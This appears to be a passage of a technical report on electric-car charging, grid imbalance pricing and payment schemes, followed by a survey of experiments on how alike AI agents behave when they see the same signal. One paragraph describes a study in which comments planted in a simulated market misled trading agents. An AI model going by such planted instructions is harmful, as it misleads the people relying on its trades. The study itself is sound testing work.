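Muratori and Rizzoni (2016), in *Residential Demand Response*, simulated homes whose software scheduled every controllable appliance, including plug-in cars, to keep the household's bill as low as possible. They found that simple time-varying tariffs could create pronounced rebound peaks once many homes had such software. They proposed two alternatives, called Multi-TOU and Multi-CPP, which replace a single shared schedule of prices with several. (TOU stands for time of use, and CPP for critical peak pricing, a very high price on a few days a year.)

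Suppose half of the 1,000 cars from the earlier example have cheap power from midnight to 3 a.m. and the other half from 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. Each car still needs three hours at 7 kilowatts, so the load stays at 3.5 megawatts all night instead of reaching 7. More groups don't necessarily help. With four groups whose three cheap hours begin at midnight, 1, 2 and 3 a.m., three groups charge at the same time from 2 to 4 a.m. and the load reaches 5.25 megawatts. The best arrangement depends on how long the cars charge, which varies from car to car and night to night.

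The groups also have to be mixed on every street. If a supplier assigns customers to two groups at random, about one in thirteen streets with 16 cars will have at least 12 cars in the same group. The supplier could correct this if it knew which homes share a transformer, but usually the network company has that information, not the supplier.

The main objection to staggered tariffs is that identical customers pay different prices. Two neighbours with electric cars pay the same for charging if both can wait for their cheap hours. But suppose each also uses 1 kilowatt-hour every night between midnight and 3 a.m. that they can't move, and power costs 10 cents in the cheap hours and 30 cents otherwise. The neighbour in the later group pays $73 a year more. Someone in the later group who leaves for work at 4 a.m. also gets only one cheap hour of charging. The supplier could swap the groups every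 month to even out the bills, but that wouldn't help the early riser in the months with late cheap hours. If customers chose their own group, most would probably prefer the early one, because their cars would be ready at 3 a.m. instead of 6.

According to Energy Systems Catapult's *Innovative demand management for Net Zero networks*, Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN) has for decades spread out demand in northern Scotland by using longwave radio signals, instead of prices, to control when storage heaters run. SSEN has promised to phase out the areas where this applies, so that households have more choice of supplier and tariff.

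### A price that rises with power

A supplier can treat everyone alike and still spread out charging if the price per kilowatt-hour depends on how fast a car charges. Valogianni, Ketter and Collins (2015), in *A Multiagent Approach to Variable-Rate Electric Vehicle Charging Coordination*, propose a price of P + a × r, where r is the charging power in kilowatts, P is the base price and a is the premium for each extra kilowatt. An hour of charging then costs

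r × (P + a × r) = P × r + a × r²

Because of the squared term, each extra kilowatt costs more than the one before. The cheapest plan therefore spreads the charging over many hours.

Suppose P is 10 cents and a is half a cent. Charging a car at 7 kilowatts for three hours costs 13.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2.84 in total. Charging it at 3.5 kilowatts for six hours costs 11.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2.47. The owner now has a reason to charge slowly, and the supplier can lower the base price to 8.25 cents so that slow charging costs $2.10, the same as at a flat price of 10 cents.

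The premium also makes the cars' response to a discount gradual. Under an ordinary price, every car charges at full power in the cheapest period, even if it is only a hundredth of a cent cheaper. With the premium, a car shifts charging to a cheaper hour only until the next kilowatt would cost the same in every hour. If one of the six hours is a whole cent cheaper, each car charges at 4.3 kilowatts in that hour and 3.3 in the others. Doubling the premium halves this difference. The supplier can therefore choose how strongly the cars respond to price differences and, if it recalculates the price from demand, keep the loop gain below 1.

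Valogianni and two colleagues tested the idea in a simulation using Dutch data on driving, household demand and electricity prices. The combined peak of homes and cars was 15% lower than with prices that varied only by time, and 17% lower than with the charging patterns recorded at charging stations. It was still 36% higher than the peak of the same homes without cars.

The grid operator doesn't know its customers' habits, so it has to find the right premium by trial and error. In the simulation, it multiplied the premium by ten after a week in which the cars used more power than planned and divided it by ten after a week in which they used less. The premium took 21 rounds to settle, or about five months if each round is a real week. As written, the rule compares weekly totals, so an overload on one night and spare capacity on another cancel out. A practical version would need to correct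 each hour separately.

In the follow-up by Valogianni, Ketter and colleagues, *Heterogeneous Electric Vehicle Charging Coordination*, owners choose how full they want their battery. The peak was 19% lower than with prices that varied only by time. Adjusting the premium over repeated rounds cut the peak in car charging by 15% when owners wanted a half-full battery, but by only 8% when they wanted a full one.

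Valogianni and colleagues acknowledge that chargers can't run at every power the software might choose. If a charger can only be off or at 7 kilowatts, the premium is the same in every hour it runs, so it gives the owner no reason to prefer one hour to another, and the choice is all or nothing again. The charger could avoid this by switching on and off within each metering period, but then all the chargers on a street could switch on in the same minutes.

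### Softening the jump in Belgium's imbalance price

Elia, Belgium's grid operator, doesn't want companies to respond to the imbalance price when the average imbalance so far in the quarter-hour is below 25 megawatts in either direction. In this range, the price is halfway between the cheapest offer to raise output and the cheapest offer to lower it. Just outside the range, the price can jump to that of the most expensive reserve in use.

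Bruninx and colleagues tested two formulas that Elia has proposed. One blends the two prices gradually. The middle price gets a weight of

e^(−(S/25)⁴)

where S is the imbalance in megawatts, and the reserve price gets the rest. If the middle price is €80 and the reserve price is €300, the two formulas give:

| Shortage in MW | Current price | Smoothed price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €80 | €86 |
| 20 | €80 | €154 |
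| 24 | €80 | €206 |
| 26 | €300 | €232 |
| 30 | €300 | €272 |
| 40 | €300 | €300 |

A smoother price doesn't necessarily produce a smoother response. If every battery discharges at full power when the price is above €200, then under the current formula they all start when the shortage passes 25 megawatts, and under the smoothed one they all start at 23.6 megawatts. The smoothing helps only if the batteries have different thresholds or respond gradually. Bruninx and colleagues adjusted Elia's example formula to match the current 25-megawatt boundaries more closely, so a gentler curve might help more.

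Elia's other proposal makes extreme prices rarer by averaging the prices of activated reserves, weighted by volume. If Elia has activated 95 megawatts of automatic reserves at €150 and 5 megawatts of manual reserves at €1,000, the price is €1,000 under the current method and would be €192.50 under the proposal.

In the simulations, this average made the price published each minute a less accurate guide to the final price in a typical quarter-hour, but it reduced the largest errors. It also gave batteries a weaker incentive to respond. With few batteries on the grid, balancing cost more than under the other formulas because the batteries helped less often. With 300 megawatts or more of added batteries, it cost less, probably because fewer of them overshot. The results followed the same general pattern under all three formulas, and Bruninx and colleagues consider it more important to reduce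 oscillations within the quarter-hour than to choose the best formula. They suggest requiring batteries to respond in a set way or penalizing those that contribute to large overshoots.

### Publishing a price that comes true

The price Elia publishes each minute is an estimate of the final price, based on the imbalance so far. It doesn't account for how batteries will respond to the published price. In *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Pavirani, Van Gompel and colleagues (2024) designed a method that includes this response in the estimate.

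Monte Carlo tree search is a planning technique best known from programs that play chess and Go, which try a move, work out the likely replies, and explore the promising lines further. Here a move is a price that Elia could publish, and the reply is the response of simulated batteries. The program adds this response to a forecast of the imbalance, tries a price for the next minute, and continues towards the end of the quarter-hour. It then publishes the first price in the most accurate sequence and repeats the search a minute later. Each search takes about ten seconds on a laptop.

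Pavirani and colleagues tested it on ten varied days from the first half of 2023. With perfect knowledge of the imbalance and 250 megawatts of batteries, it cut the average error in the published price by 20.4%. But the error fell by 16.9% even with no batteries, so most of the improvement came from forecasting the imbalance, not from anticipating the batteries' response. With a realistic imbalance forecast and 125 megawatts of batteries, the error fell by 12.8%.

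The effect on oscillation is harder to judge. In the test with 250 megawatts and perfect knowledge, the imbalance changed direction 0.75 times per quarter-hour, compared with 1.57 under Elia's method and 0.48 without batteries. This suggests the search prevented about three-quarters of the reversals that the batteries would have caused. However, the average size of the imbalance fell only from 120 to 119 megawatts.

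The operator doesn't need to know exactly how strongly the batteries will respond. Overestimating or underestimating the response made little difference to the published price's accuracy. But if the program predicted that batteries would discharge and they charged instead, the errors and the imbalance grew substantially.

If identical batteries are always fully on or off, there may be no accurate price to publish. Suppose the grid is 200 megawatts short and has 500 megawatts of such batteries. If Elia publishes a high price throughout the quarter-hour, the batteries create a surplus and the final price is low. If it publishes a low price, they charge and the final price is high. Elia could balance the quarter-hour by publishing a high price for six minutes and a normal one for nine, but the high price would then not match the final price. Pavirani and colleagues let their simulated batteries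 run at partial power because they considered this more realistic.

An operator could also publish prices chosen to steer the batteries rather than to be accurate. Pavirani and colleagues tried this by rewarding the program for reducing the imbalance as well as for accuracy. One setting reduced the average imbalance by 2.8% but made the published prices 14% less accurate. When they rewarded only the reduction in imbalance, the average price error nearly tripled and the imbalance fell by only about 8 megawatts. Battery owners who lost money by trusting such prices would soon stop following them.

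### A separate imbalance price for congested areas

The methods tested in Belgium can't prevent a local overload, because the imbalance price is the same across the country. Dutch grid operators recorded many unexpected peaks at several substations between mid-2023 and early 2024, some of which lasted for hours (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025, *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*).

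For example, suppose the Netherlands is short of power, and one region is sending so much of its own power to the national grid that it overloads the connection. The imbalance price rewards companies everywhere for charging fewer cars. This helps in most regions, but in the congested region, charging fewer cars leaves even more power to send through the overloaded connection.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that local grid operators forecast congestion for the next two quarter-hours and warn the companies affected. If the imbalance price is €300 per megawatt-hour and the day-ahead price is €80, a company with surplus power normally receives €300. In the congested region it would receive only €80, so it would gain nothing by leaving its schedule. A stricter version would pay it the price for reducing output, which is often close to zero during a shortage. Both versions change the price only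 for deviations that reduce the national imbalance. A company in the congested region that charged extra cars during the shortage would still pay €300, even though the extra charging would relieve the connection.

They simulated companies that charge groups of electric cars on part of a real Dutch network. Over a year of actual prices, the normal imbalance price led to congestion in 344 quarter-hours. The version based on the day-ahead price reduced this to 303 and the stricter version to 292, a fall of 15%. The companies lost 1.8–1.9% of their profit, about half what they would have lost if the rules had applied everywhere during congestion.

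Most of the congestion therefore remained, although the rules had removed every overload in a three-day test. This may be partly because some deviations are still profitable under the stricter rules. The rules also don't affect charging that companies have already scheduled, and they would require each company to submit separate schedules for congested and uncongested areas.

### Paying companies to limit demand

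The payment for charging companies proposed by Samende and colleagues comes from an SSEN project called the Demand Diversification Service. SSEN developed two versions.

In SSEN's *Demand Diversification Services Allocated Capacity Detailed Design* (2024), a company gets an allowance based on its customers' past peak. If they used 71 kilowatt-hours in their busiest half-hour, the allowance is 142 kilowatts. At the example prices, the company earns 1p for each kilowatt-hour within the allowance and loses 40p for each kilowatt-hour above it. A company whose customers use 1,855 kilowatt-hours in a day without exceeding the allowance earns £18.55. If they also use 39 kilowatt-hours above the allowance, the company earns £2.95.

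SSEN would also pay companies for making demand more even. It would divide average demand by demand in the highest half-hour and reward improvements in that ratio up to 80%. For the 1,000 cars, the ratio over a day is 12.5% if they all start at midnight and 25% if they spread out over the six cheap hours. A company that controls only cars would have to charge them for most of the day, including the evening peak, to get near 80%. Basing the allowance on past peaks also favors companies whose customers used to charge all at once.

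The other version ties the payment to the load on the local transformer. SSEN's *Demand Diversification Services Dynamic Congestion Response Detailed Design* (2024) gives example prices for each kilowatt-hour:

| Load as a share of capacity | Payment |
|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 0 |
| 40–50% | 1p |
| 50–70% | 2p |
| 70–80% | 1p |
| 80–90% | 0 |
| 90–100% | −1p |
| 100–110% | −5p |
| Above 110% | −50p |

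This payment depends on everyone's demand, so it is a shared price signal. If several companies see the load at 45% and all add cars to earn more, they can push it past 100%, and then they all cut back. SSEN's *Demand Diversification Services* (2024) reports that a simulation workshop had identified herding and "hunting" (oscillation) as possible problems. With an allowance, a company's payment depends mainly on its own customers' demand, so the company doesn't have to guess what others will do.

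Energy Systems Catapult and SSEN tested both versions from December 2024 to June 2025 in 165 homes connected to a simulated network. National tariffs largely outweighed the local payments. Off-peak power cost about 9p per kilowatt-hour and peak power about 33p, so charging a car with 7 kilowatt-hours outside the cheap period cost £1.68 more. Even the highest payment in SSEN's example table would offset only 14p of that. A small payment can't make it worthwhile to charge outside the cheap hours, though it could in principle spread charging within them, where waiting costs the owner nothing.

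In the last trial, peak charging fell by up to about 50% when some car owners agreed to have their charging scheduled as if they were on a flat tariff. This shows how much the cheap period was concentrating demand, but not how much the local payment alone affected peak charging. A flat tariff also loses the benefit of charging when power is cheap to produce, and some charging moved into the evening. The Catapult recommends setting schedules a day ahead because responding to the network in near real time proved complicated.

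### Agreeing on schedules before charging starts

A coordinator can try out prices on the cars' plans before any of them charge. Valogianni and colleagues cite a protocol by Gan, Topcu and Low that uses customers' reactions to steer charging into hours of low demand. A simple scheme of this kind could work as follows for 100 cars that each need 7 kilowatt-hours and can charge at 2 or 3 a.m.:

1. Each car sends the coordinator a plan for how much to charge in each hour.
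2. The coordinator adds up the plans and sets a provisional price for each hour, at 0.02 cents for every kilowatt-hour planned in it.
3. Each car changes its plan to reduce its cost at those prices.
4. They repeat this until the plans stop changing, and the cars then follow their final plans.

If all the cars initially plan to charge at 2 a.m., the price is 14 cents for that hour and zero for 3 a.m. They all switch to 3 a.m., the prices reverse, and they all switch back, so the plans never settle. Demand can swing for the same reason when a supplier recalculates each day's prices from the previous night's demand.

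The solution is to add an imaginary cost for changing plans too quickly. If a car moves m kilowatt-hours from one hour to the other, its software counts a penalty of c × m². When the prices differ by g cents, the move saves g × m, so the best amount to move is g/(2c). With c at 4, the plans settle:

| Round | Planned for 2 a.m. (kWh) | Planned for 3 a.m. (kWh) | Price at 2 a.m. (cents) | Price at 3 a.m. (cents) | Each car then moves (kWh) |
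|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0 | 14.0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 525 | 175 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 438 | 263 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 394 | 306 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 372 | 328 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.11 |

Each round multiplies the difference between the two hours by 1 − N × b/c, where N is the number of cars, b is the price increase for each planned kilowatt-hour and c is the penalty. The plans settle only if c is more than N × b/2, so more cars need a larger penalty. In this example the threshold is 1, and when c is exactly 1, every car moves all its charging in every round. The coordinator can work out how large the penalty must be because it receives the plans and sets the prices. An operator that only posts a price usually lacks this information.

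The owner never pays the penalty, and it falls to zero once the plans stop changing. Both hours end up costing 7 cents, but each car has its own plan, so the cars don't all have to pick the same hour. But equal prices give an owner no reason to stick to the plan, so the agreement has to be binding or the software has to follow it by default. Every manufacturer would have to support the same system, and owners would have to plug in before planning starts. Any car plugged in later would have to fit around the existing plans.

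### Bids and hard limits

An operator can also ask customers in advance how much they would use at each price. In the earlier two-rule market with a loop gain of 1.2, use eventually swung between 0 and 100 because the supplier set each price from the previous hour's use. If customers had submitted their demand curves as bids, the supplier could have calculated the balanced level of 45.5 immediately. When several bids are equal, the supplier can choose which to accept, so the customers don't all end up making the same choice.

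In simulations by Nazir and Hiskens, bidding alone didn't prevent oscillation among air conditioners whose rooms had all warmed to similar temperatures. Each bid covered only the next five minutes, so the coordinator could ration power then but had no warning that the units would later all switch on together again. Bids covering a whole night could include information about later demand. For example, an electric car's bid might specify 21 kilowatt-hours by 7 a.m. and let the operator choose the hours.

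Bids also help only if they come from the devices that respond to the price. Belgium sets its imbalance price from bids by companies that offer reserves. But the batteries in Bruninx and colleagues' simulation respond to the published price without bidding, so they can still overshoot.

Valogianni and colleagues argue that auctions work poorly for charging electric cars because drivers can't keep bidding for power and waiting for the result while on the road. Software could bid for them, but it would still need to know when they will be home and how far they will drive the next day.

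A limit on quantity works even if the operator has misjudged the response. If the 100 cars together may draw no more than 350 kilowatts, they can't exceed that at any price. This suits a transformer, which a load far above its rating can damage but one well below it does little harm. But a limit doesn't account for who needs the power most. If it cuts every car to half power, someone who has to drive to a hospital at 3 a.m. gets no more than a neighbour who is staying at home. SSEN's allowance is a compromise, since a company can exceed it for urgent charging if it accepts a lower payment. But if every company does so on the same night, the transformer could still be overloaded.

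### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Information needed | Who must cooperate | Failure addressed | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different cheap hours for different groups | Charging times and which homes share a transformer | Suppliers and network companies | Rebound peaks | Equal prices for identical customers |
| Price that rises with power | Each car's charging power | Suppliers and makers of adjustable chargers | Rebound peaks and overshoot | Cheap fast charging |
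| Smoothed imbalance price | Nothing new | Grid operator | Overshoot, if responders differ | Some help from batteries; with volume weighting, typical accuracy |
| Published price that allows for the response | Forecasts of the imbalance and the direction of the response | Grid operator | Misleading prices and possibly oscillation | A simple, easily explained calculation |
| Imbalance price that depends on local congestion | Congestion forecasts and schedules for each area | Local and national grid operators, trading companies | Local overloads | Some balancing help from congested areas |
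| Payment for staying within an allowance | Half-hourly demand of each company's customers | Network operators, charging companies and suppliers | Rebound peaks | The cost of the payments |
| Schedules agreed in advance | Every car's plan | Owners, manufacturers and a coordinator | Rebound peaks and oscillation | Freedom to change plans late |
| Bids | Use at each price, ideally for the whole night | All the responders | Overshoot caused by unknown demand | The simplicity of a posted price |
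| Hard limit | Load on the equipment | Whoever can restrict the devices | Peaks above the limit | Urgent use when the limit applies |

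## How alike AI agents behave when they see the same signal

Ten thousand copies of a charger's program choose the same hour because the program always gives the same answer to the same list of prices. An AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software that carries out its decisions, is less predictable because the model generates its words partly at random. Two copies with the same instructions and information can therefore decide differently. How often their decisions differ determines whether agents would crowd and overshoot as chargers and batteries can.

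Even a moderate preference in a model makes its copies' choices correlated. Suppose a model picks option A three times out of four in some situations, and option B three times out of four in others. Two copies in the same situation agree 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two fair coin flips, and across many situations their choices have a correlation of 0.25. By the earlier formula for the effective number of responders, the average choice of any number of such copies varies at least as much as the average choice of four independent agents.

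### The minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated the underlying problem in 1994 with a bar called El Farol. Suppose 100 people would enjoy an evening there if no more than 60 turn up. They all decide at the same time, without talking to one another, and know only how busy the bar was in earlier weeks. If those numbers lead everyone to expect a quiet night, everyone goes and the bar is packed, whereas nobody goes if everyone expects a crowd.

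In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the minority game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. A rule for predicting the winning side works only while few players use it. Similarly, a cheap hour on the power grid stays uncrowded only if most chargers run at other times.

If winners get one point and losers lose one, the players always lose on average, because fewer than half can win. With 11 players, the best possible result is five winners and six losers, an average of −0.09 points per player. If all 11 choose by tossing a coin, the average is about −0.25, because the split is often more uneven than five to six.

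### A stronger model among weaker ones

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, ran this game with 11 agents. Some used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest used the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results, wrote a short explanation and chose a side, without knowing which models the others used. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50.

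They wanted to know how the value of having the better model changes as more players have it. Let f be the share of agents with the stronger model. In their theory, this advantage runs out at

f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

Each weaker agent picks the side its group currently favors with probability 0.5 + e, so e measures how predictable these agents are. Each copy of the stronger model picks the opposite side with probability q, which measures the model's reliability.

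For example, in a group of 100 agents with e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, a weaker agent picks the favored side 60% of the time and the other side 40%, so on average it adds 0.2 votes to the favored side's lead. A stronger agent removes 0.6 votes from that lead. With 25 stronger agents and 75 weaker ones, each group shifts the lead by 15 votes in opposite directions, so f* is 0.25. Below that fraction, the stronger agents usually win because the side they prefer is less crowded, but above it they crowd that side themselves.

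Beyond f*, the stronger agents do worse than the weaker ones if they all keep following the same rule. If they take one another into account and divide themselves between the two sides, they keep an advantage of 2e/f, which shrinks as their share grows but stays positive. The table compares both predictions, calculated for 11 agents, with the results.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Share | Pro's advantage in points per round | Predicted if Pro agents herd | Predicted if they divide themselves |
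|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results match the herding prediction, but there is too little data for this to be strong evidence. Chong and colleagues interpolate between one and two Pro agents and estimate that the advantage vanishes at a share of about 0.13. The formula gives 0.14, using an e of 0.039 from the all-Flash-Lite runs and a q of 0.737 from the runs with one Pro agent, but the uncertainty in the data means the prediction could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The lone Pro agent's advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it may not exist.

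The reversal at 0.55 is clearer, since Pro lost in both runs. But it doesn't show that Pro had predicted the weaker agents' choices, because six agents out of 11 are a majority whenever they choose the same side, so any shared habit would make them lose. Pro agents opposed the side Flash-Lite favored in only 54% of cases, about halfway between the 50% expected if they ignored it and the 60% expected if they deliberately opposed it.

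The correlation between Pro agents was 0.22 to 0.25 when two, three or six of them played, while Flash-Lite agents were almost uncorrelated. When all 11 agents ran Pro, the correlation was 0.16, and they lost an average of 0.40 points a round. Eleven Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26, about the same as choosing by coin flip. At a correlation of 0.16, the vote of 11 Pro agents varies as much as that of about four independent agents. If the correlation stayed at that level in larger populations, which the experiment didn't test, the vote of thousands of Pro agents would vary as much as that of about six independent ones.

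### Giving each agent a random number

Chong and colleagues then gave every agent a private random number each round, which it could use in any way. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but barely changed with three. Pro's advantage didn't return in any of these cases, and the lone Pro agent lost its small apparent advantage.

The agents mostly ignored the number. In 58% of cases, Pro's choices matched the rule of picking A whenever the number was below a half, and about 50% would match by chance. Flash-Lite mentioned the number in 88% of its explanations, but its choices matched the rule only 52% of the time.

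In the theory, the right amount of randomness also depends on how many copies of an agent are playing. With the measured e and q, Pro agents would have to replace more than 26% of their choices with coin tosses at a share of 0.18, and more than 86% at a share of 0.55. An agent that doesn't know how many copies are playing can't work out the right amount.

The operator of a shared service cares more about how uneven demand is than about which model wins. The random numbers may have helped with this, because the variance of the vote with six Pro agents fell by about a third, though in a single run. The experiment used one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs per setting and Pro at low reasoning effort. It tested no share between 0.27 and 0.55, so the reversal could begin anywhere in that range.

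### Copies rewarded for being different

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a color. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another participant's answer, and others earned a reward for giving a different one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

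| Reward | Two people | Two different models | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 36% | 58% |
| For matching | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 8% | 27% |

Copies agreed less than half as often when they were rewarded for differing, so the models did respond to the reward. They also explained the task correctly and usually wrote about choosing something obscure, but copies that reason the same way may well choose the same obscure city. Results varied a lot between models. When differing was rewarded, copies of Gemma3-27B still agreed 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time.

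Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make copies of a model give different answers. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself reduced agreement by only 2 percentage points. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is, reduced it further, but copies still agreed more often than people did. The models could think of enough answers, and when they were asked to list 100 and pick one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% under the ordinary instructions. Giving the copies different procedures worked better still. When one copy picked from its list and the other followed the ordinary instructions, agreement fell to 4%, the same as for people.

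More recent models seem better at this. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing one-round games against copies of themselves, without communication. Scores run from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, and 0 matches the worst equilibrium in which all copies follow the same strategy. In two-player games that reward players for choosing differently, several small models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did well.

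Reasoning ability alone can't explain these high scores. If two copies get exactly the same input and each picks A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. To do reliably better, they need something that distinguishes them. The trials assigned one copy to be Player 1 and the other Player 2, although Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies as having no label to break the tie. If the prompts revealed these roles, a model could follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". A price broadcast to all agents doesn't give them a label like this.

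The benchmark also includes congestion games for teams, with four to six agents in total. With two options, the two best models scored about 0.5, but most of the others scored below zero. With three options, even those two fell slightly below zero. Sinishaw and colleagues left out GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models that did best in pairs, from the team games to save money.

### Overload without correlation

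In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a shared resource. Each agent earned a point for requesting when there was enough for everyone who asked, or for holding back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

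It is hard to know how much of this difference comes from model size. The runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison. Some of the figures are difficult to reconcile. The paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent, large-model runs in a group that typically took part in an overload in about a fifth of rounds. But if the resource was overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in more than half of all rounds.

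The overload rate varied with the agents' personalities. Three cautious agents sharing one unit overloaded it in 25% of rounds, about as often as three agents would if each requested it at random a third of the time. Trend-followers overloaded it in 81% of rounds and optimists in 89%. Even agents told to do the opposite of most people overloaded it in 70%.

The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Correlation measures whether agents depart from their usual behavior at the same time, and these agents usually made a request. Three independent agents that each request 80% of the time would overload a single unit in about 90% of rounds. Demand can be steady and still too high, as with the cars that all start at half past midnight. Low correlation between AI agents is therefore reassuring only if their average demand is also within capacity.

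### When agreement helps a market

Similar behavior can be an advantage in trading. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The true value of the asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents saw a rough estimate of this value, and the price stayed closer to the true value as their number grew.

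Whether similar behavior does harm depends partly on whether a choice remains right when everyone makes it. If an asset worth 120 is priced at 100, buying is right for everyone until the price reaches 120. In the minority game, however, a side stops winning as soon as most players choose it.

In the simulated market, the price moved in proportion to the average order per trader, so doubling the number of agents didn't increase their combined effect on the price, unlike doubling the number of batteries on a power grid. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about the overshoot that comes from adding more responders.

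Acting alike made pricing less accurate when the information the agents shared was wrong. Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The agents were partly following instructions, so the test measures gullibility as well as similarity.

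In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated trades, but whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference. Averaging the leftover trades over any number of models would remove only about half of their variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

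The link with capability is less certain than the correlation itself. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't 21 independent observations. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, and that randomness would lower their measured correlation. The leftover trades could include sensible reactions to news and price trends, in which case some of the similarity comes from good judgment.

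When agents have no estimate of true value to trade towards, a falling price can set off more selling. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three models traded and simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved the same way. When 400 agents used a model that sells as prices fall, a 9.2% crash deepened to 17.3%. All three models also sold everything after a single fake headline, and with 400 agents this crashed the market in every run. Hard limits on losses, enforced outside the model, prevented both problems.

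### Agents that trust their own information

In Federal Reserve experiments, language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models generally kept prices near the asset's true value in experimental markets where people typically produce bubbles and crashes.

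These findings mostly concern a different kind of herding. Economists often use the word to mean ignoring what you know and copying others. Suppose ten traders each get a private tip about a share and trade one after another. If the first five all buy, a person who trades next may buy too, despite a tip to sell. An agent that relies on its own tip sells, which stops the chain of copying.

But if all ten receive the same tip and rely on it, they all trade the same way without copying anyone. A broadcast price is such a tip. In the minority game and the El Farol problem, players can't see one another's current choices, so they can crowd together only because they reason alike. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The market experiments contain signs of both, since their language-model traders avoided bubbles but finished with more similar portfolios than people did.

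The contrary evidence still matters because many real agents will have their own deadlines, budgets and tasks. If they give most weight to this private information, they may spread out more than the minority game suggests and be less prone than people to panics that spread by imitation. The question isn't settled even for trading, since Wang and Saxena cite another survey concluding that language-model traders inherit and amplify herding.

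### Same model, same prompt, same data or same answer

Agents can act alike for several reasons, and the experiments only partly separate them.

The effect of sharing a model is the easiest to measure, because researchers can keep the question the same and change one of the models. In Ballestero and colleagues' test, changing one model cut agreement from 27% to 8% when agents were rewarded for giving different answers. That 8% was twice the rate for people, so different models also have tendencies in common.

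Prompts affect how alike copies of the same model behave. Adding an instruction to think thoroughly reduced agreement between copies from 57% to 45% when there was no reward for matching or differing. But a new prompt shared by every agent can also move them all in the same direction, as happened with Mori and Johnson's optimists. Spreading agents out requires giving them different prompts. Ballestero and colleagues tried this by giving copies the ages, jobs and other characteristics of different people. This made the copies behave more like people, but it didn't make different models diverge any further.

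Shared data affects agents whatever model they run. Ross and colleagues divide the variation in agents' decisions into three parts: one common to each family of models, one from surroundings all agents share, and one unique to each agent. If these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.5 and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. The average decision of a large population from one family then varies as much as the average of two independent agents. Adding families can raise that number to at most five, because all the agents still share the same surroundings. In the simulated market, these surroundings included the agents' starting cash and shares, which made them reach their limits at similar times.

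Finally, agents may agree because they are all correct. Researchers can rule this out by looking at mistakes or at questions with no correct answer, such as naming a color. Ross and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models, in which models agreed on incorrect answers about 60% of the time. Wang and Saxena cite another study, in which ten forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

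Mixing models to address the first of these causes may not always reduce overload. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. A mixed population that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did when there was room for fewer than about half of the models, but almost never overloaded it when there was room for more than half.

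Johnson concludes that identical, cheap software is best when capacity is scarce. However, the simplest population in the comparison was a calculation that assumed each agent independently requests the resource with exactly the right probability. The comparison shows that this kind of random choice is hard to beat, as the minority game also suggests, but not that identical language models would behave this way.

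### Paying for use

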